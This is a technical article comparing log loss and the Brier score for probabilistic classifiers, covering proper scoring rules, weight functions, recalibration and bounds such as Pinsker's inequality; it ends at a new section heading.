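# Training on log loss when the Brier score is the target: when the stand-in helps and when it misleads

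## Log loss, the Brier score and how each treats errors

A probabilistic classifier is a model that estimates the probability of an event from the facts of a case, such as a patient's test results or today's air pressure. Developers train one by choosing a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse, and adjusting the model to make its average loss over past cases as low as they can. Whoever evaluates the finished model may well use a different number, and a common pairing is log loss for training and the Brier score for evaluation. The Brier score is then the target metric, the score that finally counts, and log loss is a surrogate loss, which developers minimise in the hope that the Brier score will fall too.

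There is some reason to expect that training on log loss will also lower the Brier score, because both scores are lowest, on average, when the predictions equal the true probabilities. But trained models rarely predict those probabilities exactly, and when they don't, the two scores can penalize the same error quite differently.

### Two scores with one lowest point

Let y be the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Let p be the true probability that y = 1, and q the probability that the classifier gives. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred:

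log loss = −ln q when y = 1, and −ln(1 − q) when y = 0.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome:

Brier score = (q − y)².

Lower scores are better on both measures, and a model's overall score is its average over many cases. Log loss is also called cross-entropy, negative log-likelihood or the logarithmic score.

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, complained that arbitrary scoring systems tempted forecasters to manipulate their scores, because working out how a forecast would affect the score was often easier than analysing the weather. Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. The original formula adds the squared error for rain to the squared error for no rain,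 so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice (q − y)². Some current work keeps that convention, including *RCProb* (2026), which presents a method for extracting readable rules from ensembles of decision trees, so anyone comparing published Brier scores has to check for the factor of two. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits the logarithmic score to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1952 was also looking for a way to encourage accurate probability estimates.

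Statisticians call a score "proper" if it has the property Brier wanted. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition. A score is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution of the outcome, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

A little calculus confirms that both scores are strictly proper. The Brier score is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

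p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p.

The derivative with respect to q is 2(q − p). It is negative while q is below p and positive once q is above p, so the only minimum is at q = p. The expected log loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its derivative is

−p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

Since q(1 − q) is positive for every q strictly between 0 and 1, the sign again depends only on q − p, so the minimum is at q = p.

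Some natural scores, such as the absolute error |q − y|, fail this test. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is linear in q with slope 1 − 2p. If an event's true probability is 70%, the slope is negative, so the expected error is lowest at q = 100%. A model trained on absolute error would therefore learn to predict the more likely outcome with certainty instead of giving its probability.

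### Excess loss

Even a classifier that knows every true probability has an expected Brier score above zero, because the outcomes themselves are uncertain. At q = p the expected score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.09 for an event with a probability of 0.1. Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, found the mistaken belief that a perfect model scores 0 common enough in clinical research to need correcting. In the paper's simulations with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect predictions had a median Brier score of 0.167. Adding a random error of up to 0.2 in either direction raised the median only to 0.179, so most of the score came from uncertainty in the outcomes, which no model can remove.

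The excess loss leaves the floor out. It is the expected loss of the prediction q minus the expected loss of the true probability p. For the Brier score it is

(q² − 2pq + p) − (p − p²) = (q − p)².

Brier's example fits the formula. It rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21 (after halving Brier's figures), and one who said 20% every time would have scored 0.22. The gap is 0.01, the square of the 0.1 difference between the second forecast and the observed frequency.

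For log loss the same subtraction gives

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution lies from another. Unlike (q − p)², it depends on where on the scale the error falls. Suppose a prediction is 0.1 too high. The excess Brier score is 0.01 whatever the truth. The excess log loss is 0.020 if the true probability is 0.5, 0.037 if it is 0.1 and 0.081 if it is 0.01. Direction matters too: predicting 0.01 when the truth is 0.11 gives an excess log loss of 0.169, about double that of the reverse mistake.

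### The weight function

The two derivatives have the same shape. Each is (q − p) times a factor that depends only on q: 2 for the Brier score, 1/(q(1 − q)) for log loss. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, built their account of proper scores on this factor, which they call the weight function, w(q). They show that every smooth proper score for a yes-or-no outcome has a derivative of this form with a weight that is never negative. Where the weight is positive almost everywhere, the score is strictly proper. (They write the Brier weight as 1, ignoring a constant factor; 2 is the value that belongs to (q − y)².)

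For small errors the excess loss is close to ½w(p)(q − p)², so the weight w(p) measures how heavily a slight error is penalized at each probability. The Brier weight is 2 everywhere. The log-loss weight is 4 at a probability of 0.5, about 11 at 0.1 and about 101 at 0.01, and it grows without limit towards 0 and 1. For example, predicting 0.001 when the truth is 0.01 gives an excess log loss of about 0.014, and so does predicting 0.583 when the truth is 0.5. Under the Brier score, the excess loss from the second error is about 85 times that from the first.

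For errors of any size, the excess loss is exactly the integral of |c − p|w(c) over all c between the true probability p and the forecast q. This explains why log loss penalizes a forecast of 0.01 when the truth is 0.11 more than the reverse error. Between these values, the weight w(c) for log loss is largest at 0.01. That is also the point farthest from the truth when the truth is 0.11, so the largest weights multiply the largest distances.

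The weight w(c) can also be read as the importance of decisions made at threshold c. Suppose a doctor treats a patient whenever the predicted probability of disease is above c. If a needless treatment carries a loss of c and a missed case a loss of 1 − c, treating is the better choice exactly when the true probability is above c. A threshold of 0.05 therefore suits a disease for which missing a case is 19 times as bad as treating a healthy patient. Each threshold defines its own decision problem, with its own loss for a wrong decision. Buja and colleagues, restating a result that goes back to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966, show that a proper score adds up these losses over all thresholds, weighting each threshold by w(c).

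We can check the sum for the case where the event happens (y = 1). The doctor is then wrong at every threshold c above q, and each error adds a loss of 1 − c. With the Brier weight, the total is the integral of 2(1 − c) from q to 1, which is (1 − q)², the Brier score as first defined. With the log-loss weight, the factor 1 − c cancels, so the total is the integral of 1/c from q to 1, which is −ln q, the log loss as first defined.

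The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while log loss gives more weight to those near 0 and 1. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that log loss weights thresholds evenly by their log-odds. It gives the range between odds of 1:1,000 and 1:100 the same weight as the range between 1:10 and 1:1. The Brier score gives the second range about 46 times the weight of the first.

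Which weighting is better depends on what the predictions are for. Someone screening for a rare and deadly disease works at extreme thresholds and may prefer log loss because it emphasizes them. Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 against the Brier score's equal weighting, because it averages over thresholds that no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues respond by restricting the average to a plausible range, say 5% to 20%.

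### One score has a ceiling

The log-loss weight integrates to infinity near 0 and near 1, so the log loss on a single case has no upper limit. The table gives both losses for an event that happens (y = 1) as its predicted probability falls.

| Predicted probability q | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.810 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.980 |
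| 0.001 | 6.908 | 0.998 |

If a model lowers q, the probability it gives to the outcome that occurred, from 0.01 to 0.001, its log loss rises by 2.303. Its Brier score rises by less than 0.02 and can never exceed 1. At q = 0 the log loss is infinite, and one such case makes the average over all cases infinite.

A forecast can have a better Brier score than another and still have an infinite log loss. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, scored day-ahead solar flare forecasts for 2016 and 2017 from four agencies and universities. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast had a mean Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than Trinity College Dublin's 0.193, but its mean log loss was infinite. The forecast must have given a probability of exactly 0 at least once to an outcome that then occurred.

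People disagree about whether a wrong forecast of zero deserves an infinite penalty. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, thought it unacceptable to treat such a forecast as "an unforgivable sin". MacKay (2025) argues in *Who has the best probabilities?* that an infinite loss is accurate for a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome, because that gambler is bankrupt and out of the game. Both positions seem right for the cases their holders have in mind. A hospital that averages a model's performance over thousands of patients will probably not want one probability rounded down to zero to decide the result, but a bettor who stakes everything on each forecast might.

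### Why people train on one and report the other

One reason to train on log loss is that minimising it is equivalent to maximum likelihood, the classical method of choosing the model under which the observed data are most probable. If the cases are independent, the probability of the data set is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each outcome. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign and averaging gives the log loss. Standard software for logistic regression fits models this way. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) gives the same reason for the common use of cross-entropy in training neural networks. Log loss also has a computational advantage, which *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* (2026) notes. When the logistic function is the link function (the function relating a model's unbounded raw output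 to a probability), log loss is convex in that raw output.

People who report the Brier score tend to like that it has a maximum value. Log loss can be infinite, so software that computes it usually clips predictions away from 0 and 1, and the result then depends partly on the clipping threshold. *RCProb* includes the Brier score beside log loss for this reason.

The Brier score also splits neatly into parts. Group the cases by the prediction they received. Let f be the overall frequency of the event, and let q′ and f′ be the prediction and the actual frequency within a group. Averaging over cases, MacKay's decomposition (with the sign turned so that lower is better) is

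Brier score = f(1 − f) − average of (f′ − f)² + average of (q′ − f′)².

The first term is the uncertainty in the outcomes, which no forecaster can change. The average of (f′ − f)² measures discrimination, or how well the predictions separate positive cases from negative ones. The average of (q′ − f′)² measures miscalibration. It is zero when the predictions are calibrated, meaning that, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

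Suppose a model predicts a 20% chance for half its cases, and 10% of them turn out positive. For the other half it predicts 80%, and 70% turn out positive. The overall frequency is 0.4, so the uncertainty is 0.24. Discrimination subtracts 0.09 and miscalibration adds 0.01, which gives a Brier score of 0.16. Recalibrating would therefore lower the Brier score by at most 0.01, and any larger improvement has to come from telling the cases apart better.

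Log loss splits in a similar way, and Dimitriadis and colleagues apply one such scheme to proper scores in general. The Brier score's advantage here is mostly its simple arithmetic. The split also shows why the total alone can mislead. As Hoessly points out, a model can have a low Brier score and still be poorly calibrated, for instance because the event is rare and the uncertainty term is small.

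There are decent reasons to train on log loss and to target the Brier score, though it is less obvious that the two work well together. A model with no excess log loss also has no excess Brier score, since both require q = p in every case. But training usually stops before the model reaches that point. A change that reduces errors near 0 and 1, which log loss penalizes heavily, may enlarge errors in the middle of the scale, where log loss puts less weight. For an imperfect model, a lower log loss may therefore not bring a lower Brier score.

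## Mathematical conditions under which lowering log loss lowers the Brier score

Training on log loss sometimes sacrifices nothing on the Brier score, because the same predictions minimise both. This happens when the model can represent the true probabilities and has unlimited data, when it must give the same prediction to every case in a fixed group, and when the only remaining choice is how to recalibrate a finished model's scores without changing their order. Log loss and the Brier score also rank two calibrated forecasters the same way if one has all the information the other has.

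Most trained models fall outside these situations. Even for those models, a low enough log loss guarantees a lower Brier score, because the excess Brier score is at most half the excess log loss.

### A model that can represent the truth

Let x be the model's input for a case, and p(x) the true probability of the event given x. A model's expected excess loss is the average, over all cases, of the excess loss of its forecast q(x) relative to p(x). Under both scores, this excess loss is zero if q(x) = p(x) and positive otherwise. So if the model class contains p(x), then p(x) has the lowest expected loss on both scores, and any model that ties with it differs from it only at values of x that never occur. With unlimited data, the average training loss equals the expected loss, so training on either score leads to the same model.

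Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved a general version that covers outcomes of any kind, not just yes-or-no ones. Among all forecasts that use a given body of information, the distribution of the outcome given that information has the best expected score under every strictly proper score. The probability a model should match therefore depends on its inputs. A model whose only input is whether a patient smokes has to match the disease rates among smokers and non-smokers, but it doesn't have to identify which smokers will fall ill.

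Suppose those rates are 60% for smokers and 20% for non-smokers. A logistic regression, which makes the log-odds a straight-line function of its input, can match both with an intercept of −1.39 and a slope of 1.79 (coding non-smokers as 0 and smokers as 1). If we add heavy smokers, coded as 2, the same line gives them a probability of 90%. If their true rate is 70%, no intercept and slope can fit all three groups. The model class is then misspecified, and minimizing log loss and minimizing the Brier score may give different coefficients.

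### One prediction for each group

With only smokers and non-smokers in the data, the logistic regression has as many coefficients as groups, so it can give each group any probability. The same fitted probabilities then minimize both log loss and the Brier score, even on a small sample, whatever the true probabilities are.

The same holds for any model that sorts cases into fixed groups and gives each group a single prediction, as a decision tree does with its leaves. If a share f′ of the cases in a group turn out positive, the group's average loss is

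f′ × (loss when y = 1) + (1 − f′) × (loss when y = 0).

This is the formula for expected loss with f′ in place of p. A strictly proper score has its lowest expected value at q = p, so the average loss in the group is lowest at q = f′. For example, in a leaf with 3 positive cases out of 20, predicting 0.15 gives a Brier score of 0.1275 and a log loss of 0.423. Predicting 0.25 raises them to 0.1375 and 0.452.

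*Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (Navas, 2026) restates the general identity behind this for Bregman losses, which measure the gap between a convex function and its tangent line. The excess loss of every strictly proper score has this form, at least for scores as smooth as log loss and the Brier score. When a single prediction is used for a whole group, its average Bregman loss equals the average loss of predicting the group mean plus the loss the prediction would incur if the outcome equalled that mean. Only the second term depends on the prediction, and it is zero when the prediction equals the mean. Conversely, only Bregman losses are minimised by the mean for every distribution.

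The argument also applies when the groups are made up of cases to which a model gives the same score, rather than chosen in advance. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves that, for any strictly proper loss, the best remapping of a model's scores replaces each one with the average outcome among the cases that received it.

However, the groups have to be the same for both losses. Software that grows a decision tree chooses each split by how much it reduces a measure of impurity. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function*, point out that of the two usual measures, Gini impurity corresponds to the Brier score and information gain to log loss. Two developers who use different measures may therefore grow different trees, even though they would fill the leaves of a given tree with the same numbers.

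### Recalibration that keeps the order of cases

A developer who trusts a model to rank cases from least to most likely, but doesn't trust its probabilities, can pass its scores through a non-decreasing function. This may change the scores but never puts a lower-scored case above a higher-scored one. Isotonic regression finds the best such function for a set of cases with known outcomes. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) lists it among the standard calibration methods.

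The usual procedure is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. It sorts the cases from lowest to highest score and treats each as a block whose value is its outcome, 0 or 1. Wherever a block has a higher value than the next block, the algorithm merges the two and gives the merged block the average outcome of its cases. It stops when the values no longer fall as the score rises. The table shows the result for six cases.

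| Case | Original prediction | Outcome | Recalibrated prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Case 1 has a value of 1, which is higher than case 2's value of 0, so they merge into a block with the value 1/2. That is still higher than case 3's value of 0, so case 3 joins the block and lowers the block's value to 1/3. Case 4's value of 1 is above 1/3, so it does not join the block. Case 5's value of 0 is lower than case 4's, so cases 4 and 5 merge into a second block with the value 1/2. Since 1/2 is above 1/3, the two blocks stay separate, and case 6 keeps its value of 1.

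The Brier score falls from 0.287 to 0.194 and the log loss from 0.832 to 0.549. No other non-decreasing function of the original predictions gives a lower value of either score on these six cases.

For a block with average outcome a, the derivative of the average loss with respect to the block's prediction q is (q − a)w(q), where w is the score's nonnegative weight function. Moving q towards a therefore never raises the loss under any proper score, so one procedure can serve both log loss and the Brier score.

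Suppose two neighbouring blocks have averages a and b, with a larger than b, but the first block must not receive a higher prediction than the second. If the first prediction is below the second, at least one of them can move closer to its own block's average without breaking the order. The first can rise if it is below a. Otherwise, the second is above a, and therefore above b, so it can fall. Such a move is always possible until the two predictions are equal, which is why the algorithm merges the blocks. This argument doesn't depend on the size of the weights, so every proper loss leads to the same merges.

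Brümmer and du Preez (2013), in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules*, give the full proof and a formula for calculating each value directly. For case t, the formula uses every run of consecutive cases that includes t. It takes the lowest average outcome among the runs that begin at each possible starting case, and the value is the highest of these lowest averages. For case 4 in the table, the lowest averages for runs that start at cases 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 2/5, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. The highest is 1/2, which matches the result of merging.

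Ayer and colleagues published the algorithm in 1955 with a proof that it maximizes likelihood, which is equivalent to minimizing log loss. Later proofs covered the Brier score and other convex losses. Brümmer and du Preez wanted to include losses that are not convex, such as the cost of decisions at a single threshold. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) traces an essentially equivalent result to a theorem of Barlow and colleagues. The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of cases, as *Omnipredicting Single-Index Models with Multi-Index Models* (2024) notes.

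The agreement holds for the cases used in the fitting. In the example, any new case that the model scores at 0.9 or above would get a probability of 1. If it turned out negative, its Brier score would be 1 and its log loss infinite. The agreement also depends on being free to choose any non-decreasing function. Another standard method fits a logistic curve with two parameters, and within that smaller family the two losses can have different minimisers. Recalibration starts from a given ranking, so it can't undo differences in ranking between a model trained on log loss and one trained on the Brier score.

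### A calibrated forecaster who knows more

The remaining case of exact agreement arises when comparing finished forecasters. Suppose it rains on 40% of days. Forecaster B looks only at the season, and says 20% on half the days and 60% on the other half. Forecaster A looks at the season and the air pressure. When B says 20%, A says 10% or 30% equally often, and when B says 60%, A says 40% or 80% equally often. Both are calibrated. A does better on both scores, with a Brier score of 0.175 against B's 0.200 and a log loss of 0.527 against 0.587.

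A will also beat B on every other strictly proper score. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that all such scores split into uncertainty, discrimination and miscalibration, as the Brier score does. The uncertainty is the same for both forecasters because they forecast the same days, and both are perfectly calibrated, so their scores can differ only in discrimination.

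The expected loss of a calibrated forecast of q is q(1 − q) under the Brier score and −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) under log loss. Both functions are strictly concave, so their average value at two different points is less than their value at the midpoint. If a forecaster replaces a forecast of 20% with 10% on some days and 30% on others, and remains calibrated, the average expected loss therefore falls under both scores. For every strictly proper score, the expected loss of a calibrated forecast is a strictly concave function of q.

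In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) developed the general condition, which they call refinement. Calibrated forecaster A is at least as refined as calibrated forecaster B if someone could imitate B by adding randomness to A's forecasts while keeping them calibrated. The least refined forecaster announces the overall frequency every day, and the most refined always says 0 or 1 and is always right. DeGroot and Fienberg apply a theorem of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, which shows that A is at least as refined as B exactly when every continuous convex function of the forecasts has at least as high an average for A as for B. The negatives of the concave functions above are convex, so a more refined forecaster has a lower expected loss on every strictly proper score.

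Holzmann and Eulert reach the same ranking by comparing forecasters' information. If one forecaster has all of another's information and more, and both report the correct probabilities given what they know, the better-informed forecaster has the better expected score, unless the extra information never changes a forecast, in which case they tie.

Both conditions matter. If A rounded its 10% forecasts down to 0, it would no longer be calibrated. Its log loss would become infinite, but its Brier score would rise only to 0.1775, which is still better than B's.

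The ranking can also depend on the score when both forecasters are calibrated but each knows something the other doesn't. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) credits this point to Patton and notes that such forecasters are common in practice, since organisers of surveys and contests often encourage participants to use diverse sources of information. Suppose it rains on 20% of days. Forecaster C gives a 10% chance of rain on three days in four and 50% on the rest. Forecaster D gives 0% on two days in five, when it never rains, and one in three on the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated. C has the better Brier score (0.130 against 0.133), but D has the better log loss (0.382 against 0.417).

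Log loss and the Brier score rank C and D differently because they weight decision thresholds differently. D's forecasts lead to better decisions at thresholds below about 21%, C's do between 21% and 50%, and the two tie above 50%. Log loss puts much of its weight on low thresholds, where D is ahead. When one forecaster is more refined than another, it does at least as well at every threshold, so no choice of weights can reverse their ranking.

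### A ceiling on the excess Brier score

Outside these cases the two scores can disagree, but not without limit in both directions. For any true probability p and any prediction q,

excess log loss ≥ 2(p − q)².

For yes-or-no outcomes, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, implies that the excess Brier score, (p − q)², is at most half the excess log loss.

The proof needs only the two derivatives. Hold p fixed and let D(q) be the excess log loss minus 2(q − p)². At q = p both parts are zero, so D(p) = 0. The derivative is

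D′(q) = (q − p) × [1/(q(1 − q)) − 4].

The product q(1 − q) has a maximum of 1/4, at q = 1/2, so its reciprocal is at least 4 and the bracket is never negative. D therefore never increases as q rises toward p and never decreases as q rises past p. Its minimum is D(p) = 0, so D(q) ≥ 0 for every q, which is the inequality.

Because the inequality holds for each case, it also holds for averages. A model with an average excess log loss of 0.02 has an average excess Brier score of at most 0.01, so its predictions differ from the true probabilities by at most 0.1 in root mean square. The main mathematical support for using log loss as a stand-in is that the excess Brier score must approach zero as the excess log loss does.

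The gap between the ceiling and the actual excess Brier score depends on the true probability. For a prediction that is 0.1 too high, the excess Brier score is always 0.01, but the ceiling is 0.0102 if the true probability is 0.5, 0.018 if it is 0.1, and 0.041 if it is 0.01. The constant 2 can't be any larger, because the two sides of the inequality become nearly equal for small errors around a probability of 0.5.

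Kotłowski and Dembczyński (2018), in *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics*, express the inequality by calling log loss "4-strongly proper", where 4 is the smallest value of its weight function. They apply it to thresholded decisions, where a low excess log loss limits the excess weighted error for every relative weighting of false positives and false negatives. A developer can therefore train the model before anyone has chosen the weights.

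### No ceiling in the other direction

A low excess Brier score does not guarantee a low excess log loss. Suppose the true probability is 0.01. Predicting one in a million gives an excess Brier score of about 0.0001 and an excess log loss of 0.082. Predicting one in a trillion gives about the same excess Brier score but raises the excess log loss to 0.220. Each time the prediction is divided by a further million, the excess log loss rises by another 0.138, without limit, while the excess Brier score never exceeds 0.0001.

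Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, scored 33,134 Australian rain forecasts from the end of April 2016. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0676, but their log loss was infinite because it had rained several times after a forecast of zero. They then used log loss to fit a logistic regression to forecasts from January of that year, and passed the April forecasts through it. This lowered the log loss to 0.234 but barely changed the Brier score, which was now 0.0675. Removing the infinite log loss did not worsen the Brier score here, though a single data set can't show that it never would.

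A ceiling does exist if the predictions stay away from 0 and 1. The logarithm of any positive number t is at most t − 1. Applying this to both terms of the excess log loss gives

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ p(p − q)/q + (1 − p)(q − p)/(1 − q),

and the right-hand side simplifies to (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)). If q always lies between ε and 1 − ε, then q(1 − q) is at least ε(1 − ε), so

excess log loss ≤ (p − q)²/(ε(1 − ε)).

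With predictions between 0.01 and 0.99, the excess log loss is therefore at most about 101 times the excess Brier score. A forecast of 0.01 for an event that can't happen comes close to that limit, with an excess log loss of 0.01005 and an excess Brier score of 0.0001.

If the true probabilities also lie between ε and 1 − ε, comparing derivatives as before halves the factor, to about 51. The range narrows quickly towards the middle of the scale. When all the predictions and true probabilities lie between 0.3 and 0.7, the excess log loss is between 2 and 2.4 times the excess Brier score, and the two scores will rarely disagree by much. The choice between them is therefore less of a concern when predicting close elections or medical outcomes with near-even odds than when predicting rare failures.

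### Log loss as a ceiling for other losses

Pinsker's inequality covers one target metric. Painsky and Wornell proved a similar result for a whole family, which would help a developer who doesn't yet know how others will judge the model. Their theorem applies to binary losses that are strictly proper, smooth (with three continuous derivatives) and convex in q for each outcome. They also require that a certain and correct prediction has a loss of zero, and that errors about impossible events add nothing to the expected loss. For any such loss with weight function w,

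excess loss ≤ C × excess log loss,

where C is any number greater than half of w(1/2).

Convexity is the important assumption, because it limits how fast the weight can grow towards 0 and 1. For the expected loss to be convex in q at every p, the weight function must satisfy

−1/q ≤ w′(q)/w(q) ≤ 1/(1 − q).

Integrating outwards from q = 1/2 shows that w(q) is at most w(1/2)/(2q) for q below 1/2 and at most w(1/2)/(2(1 − q)) for q above 1/2. The log-loss weight, 1/(q(1 − q)), is larger than both 1/q and 1/(1 − q). So for all q, the weight of any loss in the family is at most w(1/2)/2 times the log-loss weight, and the bound follows from the derivatives, as Pinsker's inequality did.

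For the Brier score, w(1/2) = 2 and C can be any number above 1, so the excess Brier score is at most the excess log loss. Pinsker's inequality gives a bound half as large. The general theorem is weaker because it also covers weights that grow as fast as convexity permits, while the Brier weight is constant.

Some familiar losses fall outside the family, including the one associated with boosting (a method that combines many weak classifiers). Its weight, (q(1 − q))^(−3/2), grows faster than the log-loss weight as q approaches 0 or 1, so no constant multiple of the excess log loss can bound the excess boosting loss.

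According to Painsky and Wornell, this generality comes with a slower rate of convergence. A quantity that bounds all the others has to be among the last to reach zero. The effect is clearest for an event that can't happen. As its predicted probability q shrinks, the excess Brier score falls like q² but the excess log loss falls only like q, so at q = 0.01 the excess Brier score is 0.0001 and the excess log loss is 0.01. A developer targeting the Brier score may therefore see log loss keep improving long after the Brier score has practically stopped.

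### Optimal predictions for a sequence

In *The fundamental nature of the log loss function*, Vovk (2015) derives a similar asymmetry from the theory of algorithmic randomness. A predictor gives a probability for one outcome after another in an endless sequence. Vovk makes no assumption about true probabilities and instead compares the predictor's total loss with that of an ideal strategy that has unlimited time to compute. The predictor is optimal for the sequence if its total loss never exceeds the ideal total by more than some fixed amount.

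Vovk proved that a predictor that is optimal for a sequence under log loss is also optimal for it under every computable, proper and mixable loss. Mixability is a condition on the curvature of a loss, and the Brier score satisfies it. The proof also gives a numerical version. Write "shortfall" for the predictor's total loss minus the ideal total. Then, for the Brier score,

log-loss shortfall ≥ 2 × Brier shortfall − a constant.

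The constant 2 comes from Vovk's ratio of the curvatures of the two losses, 1/(2p(1 − p)), which is at least 2 because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4. Pinsker's inequality has the same constant for the same reason.

The converse fails. Suppose the event never happens, and a predictor gives it a probability of 1/2 in the first period, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The total Brier score, 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, stays below 0.65. An ideal predictor would have a total of about zero, so this one is optimal under the Brier score. Its total log loss after T periods is ln(T + 1), which reaches 13.8 after a million periods and keeps growing. Vovk shows that for some predictors that are optimal under the Brier score, the log-loss shortfall grows almost as fast as the square root of T.

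Vovk concludes that log loss is more selective than the Brier score and recommends it for comparing prediction algorithms. The theorem supports this recommendation if the aim is to find a predictor that is optimal in this strict sense. It is less clear that this matters to someone whose target is the Brier score, because the failures that only log loss detects by definition add no more than a fixed amount to the total Brier score. Real models also tend to fall short of the ideal on every case, so their total shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the sequence under both scores, and they are optimal under neither.

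### How quickly the probabilities improve

The bounds so far relate log loss to another loss. In *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order*, Bao and Takatsu (2024) studied the more basic question of how close predicted probabilities must be to the true ones when the excess loss is small, for any proper loss and any number of possible outcomes. This distance matters because it limits the extra error in many later uses of the predictions, such as choosing the most likely class or ranking cases.

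Bao and Takatsu proved that a bound forcing the distance to zero whenever the excess loss goes to zero exists exactly when the loss is strictly proper. A merely proper loss can fail. For example, a loss might only count whether a prediction falls on the right side of 50%. If the true probability is 70%, a prediction of 51% then has no excess loss, even though it is off by 19 percentage points. Strict propriety rules this out by definition for a single prediction. Their contribution is to show that it also guarantees one bound that holds for all true probabilities.

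Their other main result is that, for a broad class of strictly proper losses, the best possible guarantee on the distance shrinks no faster than the square root of the excess loss. The theorem assumes that the loss's lowest expected value is a continuous function of the true probabilities. It also assumes either that the loss is strongly proper, meaning its excess is at least some constant times the squared distance, or that the loss meets a milder regularity condition on how it curves when errors are small.

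Log loss reaches this limit. Rearranging Pinsker's inequality gives

|p − q| ≤ √(excess log loss / 2),

so an excess log loss of 0.02 guarantees an error of at most 0.1, and halving the guaranteed error to 0.05 means cutting the excess to a quarter, 0.005. The Brier score reaches the limit too, since the error is exactly the square root of its excess. As routes to accurate probabilities, the two losses therefore have the same worst-case rate and differ only in the constant. No strictly proper loss in Bao and Takatsu's class would do better on the rate, so a developer can't get a faster guarantee by switching to a more exotic one.

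### Distance from the truth and distance from the best model

All of these inequalities for imperfect predictions compare a model with the true probabilities, or in Vovk's case with an ideal predictor. One limit on their use is that the excess log loss is hard to know. A developer sees the total log loss, which includes the unavoidable uncertainty in the outcomes, so a total of 0.40 might come entirely from that uncertainty or include a large excess. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) makes this point about proper scores in general, noting that without the true distribution, nobody can tell whether a forecast has reached the minimum.

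The more serious limit appears when the model class doesn't contain the truth. The excess log loss then can't reach zero, and neither can the ceiling it puts on the Brier score. Painsky and Wornell write out what remains of the guarantee. Applied to the Brier score with Pinsker's constant, it is a chain of two inequalities:

lowest excess Brier score in the class ≤ excess Brier score of the model trained on log loss ≤ half the lowest excess log loss in the class.

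The chain bounds how far the trained model is from the truth, but it does not show that the model's Brier score is close to the best the class allows, which is the left-hand end of the chain.

Suppose half of all cases have a true probability of 0.01 and the other half 0.5, and a developer has to choose between two models. Model 1 predicts 0.08 for the first half and 0.5 for the second. Model 2 predicts 0.01 for the first half and 0.64 for the second.

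| | Excess log loss | Ceiling on excess Brier score | Actual excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.0259 | 0.0130 | 0.0025 |
| Model 2 | 0.0204 | 0.0102 | 0.0098 |

Model 2 has a lower log loss than Model 1 and a smaller upper bound on its excess Brier score. Its excess Brier score is within that bound but is four times that of Model 1.

Painsky and Wornell found some encouraging evidence in a small numerical test. They took three outcomes with true probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and forced the predictions to stay a set distance from those probabilities. The predictions that minimised the excess log loss also came close to minimising the squared error. But this was a favourable test, because the two losses penalise errors fairly similarly when none of the true probabilities is near 0 or 1.

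Keeping predictions away from 0 and 1 limits how much worse the model with the lowest log loss can be than the best model in the class, but the limit is usually weak. If all predictions lie between 0.01 and 0.99, Pinsker's inequality and its restricted converse together show that the chosen model's excess Brier score, measured against the true probabilities, is at most about 50 times the lowest in the class. If the predictions and the true probabilities all lie between 0.3 and 0.7, the factor drops to about 1.2. Because the bound is a multiple of the lowest excess, training on log loss can raise the Brier score further above the best in the class when every model is far from the true probabilities.

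## Why the two scores pick different models when none fits the truth

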